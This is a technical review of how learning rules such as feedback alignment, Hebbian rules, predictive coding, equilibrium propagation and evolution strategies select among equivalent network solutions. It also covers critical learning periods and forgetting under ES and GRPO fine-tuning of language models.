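Swapping or rescaling hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, so a task with one perfect solution usually has many, a property known as degeneracy. These solutions all have the same loss, so something else in training must determine which one a run reaches. Under backpropagation, the starting weights mainly determine this. Under direct feedback alignment (DFA), much of that influence comes from the random feedback matrices instead. Rules that use no task error may have one end state or a great many.

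### How gradient descent chooses

Suppose a model has two weights, its output is w₁ + w₂ and the target is 2. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 is a perfect solution. The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent never changes the difference between them. It therefore ends at the solution closest to its start. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0).

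*Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023) describes how, when linear regression has more weights than the data can determine, gradient descent finds the solution closest to the starting weights in straight-line distance. If every run fits the data perfectly, the order of the data doesn't affect which solution it finds. The result holds approximately for deep networks that stay near their starting weights, as they often do in fine-tuning. An update rule with a different geometry reaches a different solution from the same start.

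### Random feedback in a two-weight network

The network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with perfect solutions on the positive and negative branches of the curve w₁w₂ = 1, is small enough to follow by hand. Write g = 1 − w₁w₂ for the remaining gap and b for the fixed random feedback weight. For an input of 1, the two rules make these changes:

Backpropagation: Δw₁ = ηw₂g, Δw₂ = ηw₁g

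Feedback alignment: Δw₁ = ηbg, Δw₂ = ηw₁g

Under backpropagation, the sum of the weights grows in magnitude and their difference shrinks. A run with small starting weights therefore ends near (1, 1) if their sum is positive and near (−1, −1) if it is negative.

Under feedback alignment, w₂ changes by w₁/b for each unit of change in w₁, so with small steps w₂ − w₁²/(2b) stays constant. From a small start this constant is close to zero. Combining that with w₁w₂ = 1 gives w₁ ≈ ∛(2b), so the sign of the feedback weight b determines which branch the run reaches. A run with b = 1 ends near (1.26, 0.79), even if both weights began slightly negative, and a run with b = −1 ends near (−1.26, −0.79).

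This works only if the starting weights are small. With b = 1, a run from (−2, −0.4) stays on the negative branch and ends near (−1.94, −0.52). A solution is stable under feedback alignment when w₁² + bw₂ is positive, which is also the condition for the update to lie within 90 degrees of the backpropagation update. Chu and Bacho (2023), in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, show more generally that agreement with the gradient is a stability criterion for the points where feedback alignment can settle. In their experiments, however, networks with high agreement sometimes performed poorly.

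### Align, then memorise

Refinetti and colleagues analysed this kind of selection in larger networks. They trained a "student" network with K hidden units to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network with M hidden units and fixed random weights. The student saw each random input only once. Both networks had a single output, so the feedback was a list of K random numbers, one for each of the student's hidden units.

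They first gave both networks the same number, K, of sigmoidal units, whose response is an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero. Flipping the signs of such a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so there are 2ᴷ perfect solutions for each ordering of the units. Backpropagation can reach any of them, depending on the starting weights.

The analysis of DFA begins with all the student's weights at zero. Backpropagation would never leave this point, because every gradient there is zero. Under DFA, each hidden unit's incoming weights change in proportion to the output error times the unit's feedback number. The error is the same for every unit, so all the incoming weights grow along one direction, scaled by their feedback numbers. The units' activities then have the same scaling. The outgoing weights follow the true gradient, which is the error times the activity,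 so they grow in proportion to the feedback as well. For a teacher whose hidden units have incoming weights at right angles to one another, the early growth of the outgoing weight of unit k is

dW₂ᵏ/dt = (2/π²) η² ‖W̃₂‖² Fₖ t

where W̃₂ is the teacher's list of outgoing weights and Fₖ is the feedback number. This is the alignment phase, and it ends on a plateau where the test error stops falling. Each student unit is now correlated with all the teacher's units, and no unit has specialised.

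In the memorisation phase, the student's units take on separate roles and the outgoing weights stop being exactly proportional to the feedback. The student ends at a perfect solution in which each outgoing weight still has the same sign as its feedback number. Of all the solutions with equally low loss, DFA reaches the one most aligned with the feedback, which Refinetti and colleagues call degeneracy breaking.

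The signs may not fully determine which solution the student reaches. If the teacher's outgoing weights are all equal, reordering the student's units leaves the alignment unchanged, so the starting weights could still determine which student unit copies which teacher unit. The feedback can also block learning. The student never left the plateau when it started from zero and its feedback was at right angles to the teacher's outgoing weights.

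### Four-layer networks with shared feedback

In the key test, Refinetti and colleagues trained four-layer image classifiers, with 100 units per layer, for 1,000 passes through either MNIST or CIFAR-10, with the images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The networks had different starting weights but the same feedback matrices. After training, the cosine between the networks' full weight vectors was at most 0.01 under backpropagation and between 0.5 and 1 under DFA, although the training loss followed a very similar course under both rules.

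Their algebra for linear networks helps to explain this agreement. If the weights start at zero, the second layer's weight matrix always has the form

W₂ = F₂A₂F₁ᵀ

where F₁ and F₂ are feedback matrices and A₂ is a small square matrix with one row per output. In a ten-class network with 100 units per layer, W₂ has 10,000 entries, but A₂ has only 100. The shared feedback supplies the rest of the structure. The image classifiers were nonlinear and didn't start from zero, so the formula describes them only roughly.

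Two lists of weights with a cosine of 0.5 still differ. If each consists of a shared part plus an unrelated remainder, and the remainders are equal in length, the shared part accounts for half of each list's squared length. The other half could include traces of the starting weights.

Part of the contrast between backpropagation and DFA may come from how the hidden units are ordered. Refinetti and colleagues compared weights without first matching the units, and two networks with identical behaviour but differently ordered hidden units can have a cosine similarity near zero between their weights. Shared feedback matrices remove much of this problem for DFA because they tie each hidden unit to its own feedback weights. The experiment also compared weights and not answers to unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't show that the DFA networks generalised more alike.

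Under direct feedback alignment (DFA), the trained weights depend less on the starting weights than under backpropagation, but they also depend on feedback matrices, which backpropagation doesn't have. Two laboratories that share their feedback matrices should get more similar weights than two that draw their own. A seed study of DFA should vary the feedback matrices and the starting weights separately, since changing both at once would hide their separate effects.

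### When the feedback decides whether a network learns

An unlucky random draw of feedback weights can prevent a ReLU student network from learning the task. Flipping the signs of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights changes its contribution, so the student can't use this flip to correct an outgoing weight of the wrong sign. In the example that Refinetti and colleagues tested, the teacher's M outgoing weights were all +1, and the student reached zero test error only if at least M of its K feedback weights were positive.

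With K = 3 and M = 2, there are eight equally likely patterns of sign. Three have exactly two positive numbers and one has three, so the chance of success is 4/8. The formula printed in their paper gives a different answer:

P(learn) = (1/2ᴷ) Σ C(K, k), with k running from 0 to M

C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from K. For K = 3 and M = 2, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3, which gives 7/8. Summing from M to K instead gives 4/8, the value that follows from the stated condition. Two other network sizes help show which range is right.

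| Student units K | Teacher units M | Chance from the stated condition | Chance from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4/8 | 7/8 |
| 8 | 2 | 247/256 | 37/256 |

Refinetti and colleagues found that some students with K = M failed and almost every student with K = 4M succeeded. Both results fit the stated condition but contradict the printed range, which is probably a misprint.

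Extra units help because they create more solutions that fit the data perfectly, which makes it more likely that one of them aligns with the feedback. Convolutional networks have much less freedom because they reuse the same weights across an image. Refinetti and colleagues show that alignment requires a weight matrix to match a product of random feedback matrices, which a matrix constrained in this way generally can't do. *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback* (2023) also gives this as a possible reason DFA has difficulty training convolutional networks.

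*How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) found a similar dependence on capacity when a model approximates a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Feedback alignment reaches the best solution if the factors are large enough to reproduce the matrix exactly, but can end up far from it if they are too small. Even when their errors are roughly equal, feedback alignment and gradient descent can learn very different representations.

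### What remains of the starting weights

Small starting weights make it easier for feedback to control the outcome, but their details can still matter. Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, found that feedback alignment can learn the components of a task roughly in order of importance, but that some starting weights make it learn negligible components before the main ones. Stopping training early could therefore produce very different models from different starting weights, even if both would eventually fit the task.

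*Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar condition for a variant called sign feedback alignment. In a two-layer network, the variant is guaranteed to keep its alignment if each hidden unit's incoming weights start no more than √2 times as large as its outgoing weight.

Other rules let the feedback weights learn too. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these. Weight mirror, for example, strengthens a feedback connection when the units at its two ends are active together and makes it decay steadily. If the feedback comes to match the forward weights, it no longer pulls every run towards one fixed pattern, and the starting weights should again influence the result. This is an inference from the form of the rules, because the paper measured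 accuracy and stability and did not compare end states. Weight mirror was very sensitive to its settings, and those tuned for one image classifier failed completely on others.

### Hebbian rules: one end state or many

Without a task error, a learning rule selects among stable summaries of its inputs rather than among solutions to the task, and the summary it reaches may or may not be useful for a task. *A Theory of Local Learning* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2015) shows that stacked layers trained with purely local rules can learn interesting representations but not complex input–output functions, unless a backward channel carries information about the targets to the deep layers.

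Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, proved that his rule has essentially one end state. Let λ₁ be the variance of the inputs along their direction of greatest variation and λᵢ the variance along another principal direction. Let rᵢ be the weight vector's component along direction i divided by its component along the leading direction. Averaged over the inputs, this ratio obeys

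drᵢ/dt = (λᵢ − λ₁) rᵢ

Since λ₁ is the largest variance, the ratio of every other component to the leading one shrinks to zero, and only the leading direction remains. This fails only when the starting weights have no component along that direction, which almost never happens with random weights. The sign of that starting component determines which way the final weights point, but the two outcomes differ only in the sign of the output, which a later layer can undo. If two directions tie for the largest variance, however, the ratio between their components never changes, and the unit keeps its initial mixture of the two.

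In competitive Hebbian learning, the units in a layer compete to respond to each input and the winner learns most, which can lead to several end states. Suppose four equally common inputs lie at the corners of a rectangle, (±1.5, ±1), and each of two units moves towards the inputs it wins until it settles at their average. The units can divide the inputs into left and right pairs or into top and bottom pairs. Both arrangements are stable, because every input is closer to its own unit than to the other. The left-right split summarises the inputs better, with an average squared distance from input to unit of 1, compared with 2.25 for the top-bottom split. The starting weights can determine which split the layer reaches.

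Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, used a softer competition, in which every unit learns in proportion to its share of the response:

Δwᵢₖ = η yₖ (xᵢ − uₖwᵢₖ)

Here uₖ is the total weighted input to unit k and yₖ is its share after competition. Journé and colleagues trained each layer completely and froze it before training the next, so any chance difference in the first layer changes the inputs to every later one. Moraitis and co-workers, who introduced the rule in earlier work, used it to train networks with a single hidden layer that classified handwritten digits with 96.94% ± 0.15 accuracy. If the layers reached different arrangements, these were about equally useful for that task. Journé and colleagues didn't compare the learned features across different starting weights, but they report that their adaptive learning rate makes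 training more robust to those weights.

The clearest case of several end states is the BCM rule, which Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (1982), in *Theory for the Development of Neuron Selectivity*, proposed to explain how cells in the visual cortex come to respond to particular stimuli. A common version is

Δw = η v(v − θ)x

where x is the input, v is the unit's response and θ is a threshold that follows the average of v². Responses above the threshold strengthen the active connections, and weaker positive responses weaken them.

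Udeigwe, Munro and Ermentrout (2017), in *Emergent Dynamical Properties of the BCM Learning Rule*, worked out the possible end states for one unit and two stimuli. If the stimuli are equally common, the pair of responses can come to rest at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) or (0, 2). Only the last two can be stable, so the unit learns to respond to one stimulus and ignore the other. When the stimuli are at right angles, have unit length and initially produce positive responses v₁ and v₂, the averaged rule gives

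d/dt log(v₁/v₂) = (η/2)(v₁ − v₂)

The larger response therefore grows relative to the smaller one, and the unit becomes selective for whichever stimulus it responded to slightly more strongly at the start. *A Three-Threshold Learning Rule Approaches the Maximal Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks* states more generally that, without further constraints, BCM units become selective to a random subset of their inputs, and that the subset can depend on the starting conditions.

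Lawlor and Zucker (2014), in *An Online Algorithm for Learning Selectivity to Mixture Means*, prove that for K linearly independent stimuli with different frequencies, the BCM rule has K stable states, each responding to exactly one stimulus. They explain that BCM has so many stable states because it is related to a quantity based on products of three inputs, which has many peaks. Oja's rule, which finds the direction of greatest variance, maximises a quantity based on products of two inputs, which has a single peak apart from the choice of sign.

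A change of end state under BCM alters which stimulus produces a response, unlike a change of sign under Oja's rule. The difference between runs may be smaller across a whole layer. Lawlor and Zucker show that laterally connected units following a modified BCM rule each learn a different component of the data. Every run could then learn the same components and differ only in which unit represents each one.

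The threshold must also adapt quickly enough. In one simulation by Udeigwe and colleagues, the unit settled on a stimulus when the threshold's time constant was 0.25 times the weights' time constant. At 1.7 times, its responses oscillated but it remained selective, and at 2.5 times it was no longer selective. With a slow threshold, the starting weights may no longer lead to a lasting preference for any stimulus.

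### Should predictive coding inherit SGD's behaviour?

A rule that computed the exact gradient would reach the same solution as SGD from the same starting weights and batches, and its runs would vary in the same way. A close approximation can reach a different solution, because small errors matter more when many solutions are equivalent. The loss is constant along a valley of perfect solutions, so a slight but consistent bias on the way into the valley can change where a run ends.

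Predictive coding shows how this can happen. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, start from a known result for linear networks: once the activities have settled, predictive coding descends the loss divided by a factor that depends on the weights. For the two-weight network, this gives

F = (1 − w₁w₂)² / 2(1 + w₂²)

The perfect solutions are the same as for backpropagation, since F is zero exactly when the loss is zero, but the slope leading to them is different. Near the origin, w₁ changes in proportion to w₂, as it does under backpropagation, but w₂ changes in proportion to w₁ + w₂ rather than w₁. Following the slope from small starting weights gives the end points in this table.

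| Learner | What determines the branch | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Sign of w₁ + w₂ at the start | (1.00, 1.00) or (−1.00, −1.00) |
| Predictive coding | Sign of w₁ + 1.62w₂ at the start | (0.91, 1.10) or (−0.91, −1.10) |
| Feedback alignment | Sign of b | (1.26, 0.79) or (−1.26, −0.79) for b = ±1 |

The solution that predictive coding reaches also depends on the starting weights, but if small starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, about 7% of them lead the two rules to opposite branches. Predictive coding leaves the region around the origin faster. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports the same tendency in a toy network, where predictive coding avoided the flat region at the origin and took a more direct path to the nearest solutions.

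The difference between predictive coding and backpropagation should shrink in wide networks. Innocenti and colleagues prove that, in linear networks with suitably scaled weights and learning rates, the relative gap between the two rules' gradients falls in proportion to depth divided by width. They also found close agreement in nonlinear networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, provided that the activities settled. But the proof assumes a nonzero gradient, which excludes perfect solutions, and the experiments lasted only 100 training steps. The two rules may therefore still reach different solutions, even though they agree early in training.

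*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) finds that predictive coding and backpropagation agree least in deep, narrow or pretrained networks. It measures how directly each update moves a network's outputs towards the target. One of its examples has a single input, a single hidden unit and two outputs, one already correct and one wrong, with all weights starting at 1. Working through the first update shows that backpropagation changes the correct output half as much as the wrong one, while predictive coding changes it two-fifths as much. In larger linear networks, predictive coding also needed fewer training examples than backpropagation.

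The result for pretrained networks is the most relevant to fine-tuning. Gradient descent runs that start from the same weights are more likely to end in the same region, but predictive coding may move away from those weights in a different direction. A direct test would be to train networks to convergence with each rule, using the same initial weights and batches, at several widths. Pairs of SGD runs with different data orders would provide a baseline for how much solutions normally differ. This test is becoming practical on larger tasks, since *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) has extended predictive coding to ImageNet.

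### Where equilibrium propagation departs from the gradient

Equilibrium propagation should match SGD when its nudge towards the target is very weak, but practical nudges are finite. *PotentialEP* (2026) derives the error for a version that nudges the network in both directions. For each component of the gradient, the relative error is about

β²|G‴(0)| / 6|G′(0)|

where β is the strength of the nudge, G′(0) is the true gradient component and G‴(0) measures how sharply the response to nudging bends. A small component can therefore have a large relative error, unless G‴(0) is small too. Directions in which the loss is nearly flat have small gradient components, and those are the directions that separate equivalent solutions. An update could match the gradient closely overall and still be unreliable there.

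A consistent error can also ruin training. In a table of published CIFAR-10 results, Journé and colleagues list 13.4% accuracy for equilibrium propagation with a one-sided nudge, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Choosing the nudge's sign at random raised accuracy to 78.5%. Random signs add noise, but they keep the error from always being in the same direction. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* also attributes the method's early failure on larger tasks to this bias, and reports that using both signs brought it close to backpropagation on CIFAR-10.

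*Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) proves that, in systems with thermal noise, the update from a strong nudge follows the exact gradient of a different objective, the difference in free energy between the nudged and free systems. On this view, a strongly nudged network optimizes that objective rather than poorly approximating SGD, so there is little reason to expect it to reach the same solution as SGD.

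Even with a very weak nudge, the gradient estimate can be wrong. The standard theory assumes that the network settles by descending an energy function, but *Thermodynamic Networks* (2026) shows that the estimate is biased when the dynamics also have a rotational part, which no energy function can describe. Correcting the bias takes considerable computation, and the alternative is to calculate the gradient outside the network. If some of that rotation came from fixed properties of a physical device, runs on the same device would share a bias, much as DFA runs can share their feedback matrices.

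## The lasting influence of early training

What a network learns first may matter as much as its random starting weights and any random feedback matrices. Discussions of early training often mix three claims. One is that an early event, such as a period of bad data, has an effect that later training can't remove. Another is that a feature learned early keeps a rival feature from developing. The third is that running the same training stages in a different order produces a different model. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, order may matter only because the most recent stage has the strongest influence.

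### Blurred images and permanent marks

A kitten that can't use one eye early in life keeps poor vision in that eye, while the same deprivation in an older animal does little harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar critical period in image classifiers. They trained a convolutional network with SGD on photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. For the first part of the run, they blurred each photograph by shrinking it to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging it again. The network then trained on sharp images for 160 more epochs (passes through the data).

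If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as in a network trained only on sharp images. In another experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no harm later.

The kind of damage also mattered. Networks recovered fully from a period of training on upside-down images or scrambled labels. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the task. Achille and colleagues conclude that blur does extra damage because the network learns that images have no fine detail.

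They tracked changes inside the network with Fisher information, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In normal training, Fisher information rose quickly and then fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur when it was high. The middle layers normally carried most of this information, but after 100 epochs of blur the top layers carried more of it, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even when the images became sharp.

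The damage is less permanent than it first appeared. In the main experiment, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, including while the network trained on blurred images. A network that switched to sharp images at epoch 60 therefore began training on them at only 16% of the original learning rate, and every later step was smaller in the same proportion. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect and then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images began. The reset nearly closed the accuracy gap. It also fully closed the gap left by warm-starting, in which a network trains on a small part of the data (here 1,000 images) before training on the rest.

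Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the falling rate can't be the whole cause. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiment, and Pawlak found that networks recovered better when the learning rate after the blur was higher. The damage is therefore "permanent" only under a particular training schedule.

Some effects of early training may also be hard to detect from overall accuracy. When Pawlak corrupted the early images of only some classes, the finished networks often confused those classes with the others, even where overall accuracy remained high. Pawlak reports that resetting the learning rate was less effective against this kind of damage.

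### The butterfly effect

A change far smaller than a blur can also alter the course of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) refined the forking test. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical batches in the same order. Any loss barrier between the finished networks must therefore come from the change in weights.

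Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between two small image classifiers. The same change made after 0.5% of training produced a much smaller barrier. By the halfway point, only large changes, about a tenth of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate made the runs more stable, but even together did not remove the early sensitivity.

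Matching the hidden units did not lower the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues argue that the networks had learned different functions. A better matching method might still lower the barriers. The networks' internal representations also differed more when the change was larger or came earlier.

This sensitivity gives a developer little control, because changing one weight sends a run to a different basin and the developer cannot predict which one. Blurring the input images, by contrast, pushes every network towards coarse features.

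The result suggests that perturbation seeds should matter a great deal for ES from random starting weights, because even the first update moves every weight by a random amount. That would fit the barriers that Lange and Sprekeler found between ES solutions. However, Kwok and colleagues tested gradient training, and ES might become stable at a different point.

A longer shared history of pretraining did not always make runs more alike. Image classifiers became more stable with more pretraining. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the longest-trained version had the largest barriers on two of the language tasks. A larger language model, OLMo, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics. They suggest that the models had fitted the pretraining text too closely and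 become brittle. In an ES forking test on a language model, barriers may therefore not shrink steadily from early checkpoints to late ones.

### How a head start blocks a rival

Blur may do lasting harm because coarse features, once learned, leave too little error for the network to learn fine ones. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies this kind of competition in networks simple enough to analyse. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, so any lasting harm can't come from nonlinear effects such as units that stop responding.

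Their first model had two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs added up to the network's answer. When they temporarily stopped one pathway from learning at the start of training, the other pathway learned every feature, and the blocked one never caught up. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network hadn't yet learned, and a late block changed almost nothing. If they permanently removed one feature from the working pathway, the blocked pathway later learned that feature and no others.

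The competition follows from how gradients pass through several layers. Suppose each pathway multiplies its input by D equal weights w, so its strength is K = wᴰ. If g is the remaining gap between the output and the target, gradient descent with small steps gives

dK/dt = D K^(2 − 2/D) g

With one layer, the exponent of K is zero, so both pathways grow at the same speed. With two layers, growth is proportional to strength, so a pathway that starts ten times stronger stays ten times stronger. With three or more layers, the stronger pathway increases its relative lead. Both pathways stop growing when the gap closes.

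The block changed the network's internal organisation but not its behaviour on this task, because the overall answer was the same whichever pathway produced it. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports something similar for nonlinear image classifiers with two inputs. Blurring one input early in training permanently reduced the network's use of it, more so in deeper networks. Accuracy fell less sharply, because the network could rely on the other input.

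In their second model, Kleinman and colleagues showed when early training also harms generalisation. A deep linear network had to fill in a 100 × 100 table from a sample of its entries. The table had rank 5, meaning it was a sum of five simple patterns. Networks first trained on a rank-10 table did worse on the new one if the first stage lasted long enough, while starting with a rank-2 table did no harm. The rank-10 group kept using extra patterns, which fitted the known entries but gave poor predictions for the missing ones.

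This damage occurred only when the network had more than one layer and the data were scarce. Depth let early learning shape what came later. Single-layer networks showed no effect because they learn each entry separately and never generalise to the missing ones. The effect also disappeared when the network saw 4,000 entries instead of 2,000, because few wrong solutions could fit the larger set.

### Critical periods without backpropagation

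If depth and limited data are enough to cause critical periods, then critical periods should also occur in networks trained without backpropagation. This is an inference, because Kleinman and colleagues derived their equations for gradient descent. The two-pathway model can also be worked out for DFA.

Suppose the target is 1 and both pathways start from very small weights. A block holds pathway B at a strength of 0.01 until pathway A reaches 0.1. Under DFA, all the feedback weights are 1. The table shows B's final share of the output.

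| Layers in each pathway | B's final share, backpropagation | B's final share, DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% |

Under DFA, a head start still matters more in deeper networks, but less than it does under backpropagation. Backpropagation sends the error through B's own upper weights, so a weak pathway receives a weak signal. DFA sends the error through fixed weights, so B's lowest layer learns as fast as A's as soon as the block ends. If the two pathways had different feedback weights, the one with stronger feedback could overtake the other despite starting late.

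ES follows the gradient of a smoothed reward on average, so a pathway's head start should matter about as much as it does under backpropagation. But while both pathways are weak, noise in the updates could put either one ahead. Current ES runs on language models tend to use a constant step size, which removes the part of the blur effect that comes from a falling learning rate.

Whether early training has a lasting effect under Hebbian learning may depend on the rule. A single unit trained with Oja's rule should have no critical period, because its weights move towards whichever direction varies most in the current data and away from any earlier one. A BCM unit trained on only one stimulus at first should keep its preference for it, because it will respond more strongly to that stimulus when a second appears, and the rule will widen the difference. In the layer-by-layer method of Journé and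 colleagues, a first layer trained on blurred images would be frozen before training on sharp ones began, so the method itself would make the damage permanent.

These are predictions from the equations. No published machine-learning experiments seem to test Hebbian or spiking networks for critical periods, and there may be none on layer-by-layer training either. Neuroscientists' models of visual development may include comparable simulations. A good first test would be to repeat the blur experiment with DFA on handwritten digits. Achille and colleagues found a critical period in a fully connected digit classifier trained with gradients, and DFA can train fully connected networks.

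### ES before GRPO, and GRPO before ES

The best evidence on stage order for ES comes from Ba and colleagues, who trained language models on GSM8K with ES followed by GRPO, or with GRPO followed by ES. Both orders used the same total number of updates, split equally between the two stages. They tested the models on several benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives Pass@32, the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer among 32 samples. They trained the last model in the table on a harder set of mathematics problems.

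| Model | Before training | ES only | GRPO only | ES, then GRPO | GRPO, then ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.4 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 79.3 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 88.9 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 91.4 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 93.4 |

The order made a difference of 13.6 points for the Llama model, or 27 of the 198 questions, but no more than 2 points for the others. Ba and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs with different seeds, so the Llama result may reflect one unusual run. The Greek reasoning models described earlier show that runs can differ widely when only the seed changes.

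The difference in Pass@32 on GPQA mainly shows that the model trained with GRPO last gave less varied answers, not that it knew less science. Each question has four options, so random guessing would give a Pass@32 of about 99.99%. On single answers, the two Llama models scored 24.4% and 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

That fits with how GRPO is known to concentrate a model's probability on fewer responses. The order effect could then be due to recency, with the final stage determining how varied the answers are. But recency doesn't explain why ES followed by GRPO scored 9 points lower than GRPO alone, even though GRPO alone had twice as many GRPO updates. Either the ES stage made the model more prone to this narrowing, or the run was unusual.

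GPQA also accounts for all of Llama's average difference across the six benchmarks. Without it, average Pass@32 is 75.9 for ES first and 75.6 for GRPO first. For the DeepSeek model, ES first scored 76.7% on the 2024 edition of a mathematics competition, compared with 63.3% for GRPO first, but on the 2025 edition it scored 50.0%, compared with 56.7%. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the gaps are four problems in 2024 and two in 2025. Ba and colleagues say that the better order depends on the task, but differences this small could also come from chance. To show a real order effect, they would need to train each sequence with several seeds and compare the gap between the orders with the spread within each.

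### Does ES erase earlier abilities?

Early training can have a lasting influence only if later training preserves what the model learned. Researchers disagree about how well ES does this. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 200 examples of the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. During training, they also tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. With ES, Countdown accuracy neared its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

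Hoy and colleagues found smaller losses. Over their four training tasks, ES lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. They also trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with one seed. Under ES, its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% just after training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three, while under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

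Ba and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about ES. On five benchmarks unrelated to the training data, ES raised average Pass@32 by 0.2 to 2.2 points for all three models trained on GSM8K, while GRPO lowered it. Average single-answer scores changed by −0.5 to +1.4 points under ES and by +0.7 to +2.3 points under GRPO. ES largely preserved performance on these benchmarks, but its advantage over GRPO was in the variety of its answers.

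Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting on a small training set, but they did not test this by varying the size of the set. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, and report that performance on new examples of each task improved without signs of overfitting. This result doesn't rule out Ba and colleagues' explanation, because a model can become too specialised in arithmetic puzzles even while it improves on new puzzles of that kind.

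Another possible cause is how far the weights drift. According to the random-walk formula, ES changes a typical weight by about α√(T/N) after T steps. The table gives this estimate for the three studies. The figure for Abdi and colleagues assumes that they kept the step size of Qiu and colleagues, whose code they used. The figure for Ba and colleagues is based on about 230 updates, the number needed for two passes through GSM8K.

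| Experiment | ES steps | Predicted change per weight | Effect on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | About 230 | 0.0007 | Average single-answer accuracy changed by −0.5 to +1.4 points |
| Hoy and colleagues, one task | 100 | 0.0014 | MMLU fell 0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues | 500 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag fell about 10% from its best |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 400 | 0.0027 | MMLU fell 3.7 points |

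The models that drifted least also forgot least, so much of the disagreement may come from the step sizes and the length of training. Drift can't explain all of it, since Abdi and colleagues found a large loss at a moderate distance. They used a different test and a smaller model than the one in Hoy and colleagues' main experiments.

### Why random drift causes forgetting

A short calculation shows how random drift can damage an old ability. Suppose a model starts near a minimum of the loss on an old task, and let H be the matrix of curvatures of that loss. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the old loss rises by about ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ. If Δθ is a random walk with the same variance in every direction, the average rise is

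½ (α²T/N) tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. The damage grows with the number of steps, and it continues after the new task has stopped improving, because standardised rewards keep the ES steps at full length. This matches the continuing fall that Abdi and colleagues found on HellaSwag.

The formula also suggests that halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would give about the same progress on the new task with half the expected damage. A larger population would also reduce the damage.

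Hoy and colleagues provide more direct evidence for this account. They moved a model's weights along the direction ES had taken and along random directions, and found similar damage to untrained abilities. Moving the weights in GRPO's direction did more damage per unit of distance, but GRPO itself moved them much less.

*More Than Memory Savings* (2025) argues that zeroth-order training reduces forgetting because it favours flat minima, and *ZeroFlow* (2025) reports that methods using only forward passes can reduce forgetting across a range of benchmarks. These findings need not conflict with the results above, because the flat-minimum argument concerns H, while the random-walk argument concerns the distance travelled, and a method forgets little if either is small enough. MeZO may forget less for both reasons, since it should also drift less than ES.

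Forgetting is not inevitable in gradient training either. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift in a model's behaviour on its pretraining data, and finds that training on text the model generated can greatly reduce forgetting. Most of its experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights. ES could use the same idea by adding a reward for keeping the model's output on such text unchanged, but this would limit only drift that affects the chosen text.

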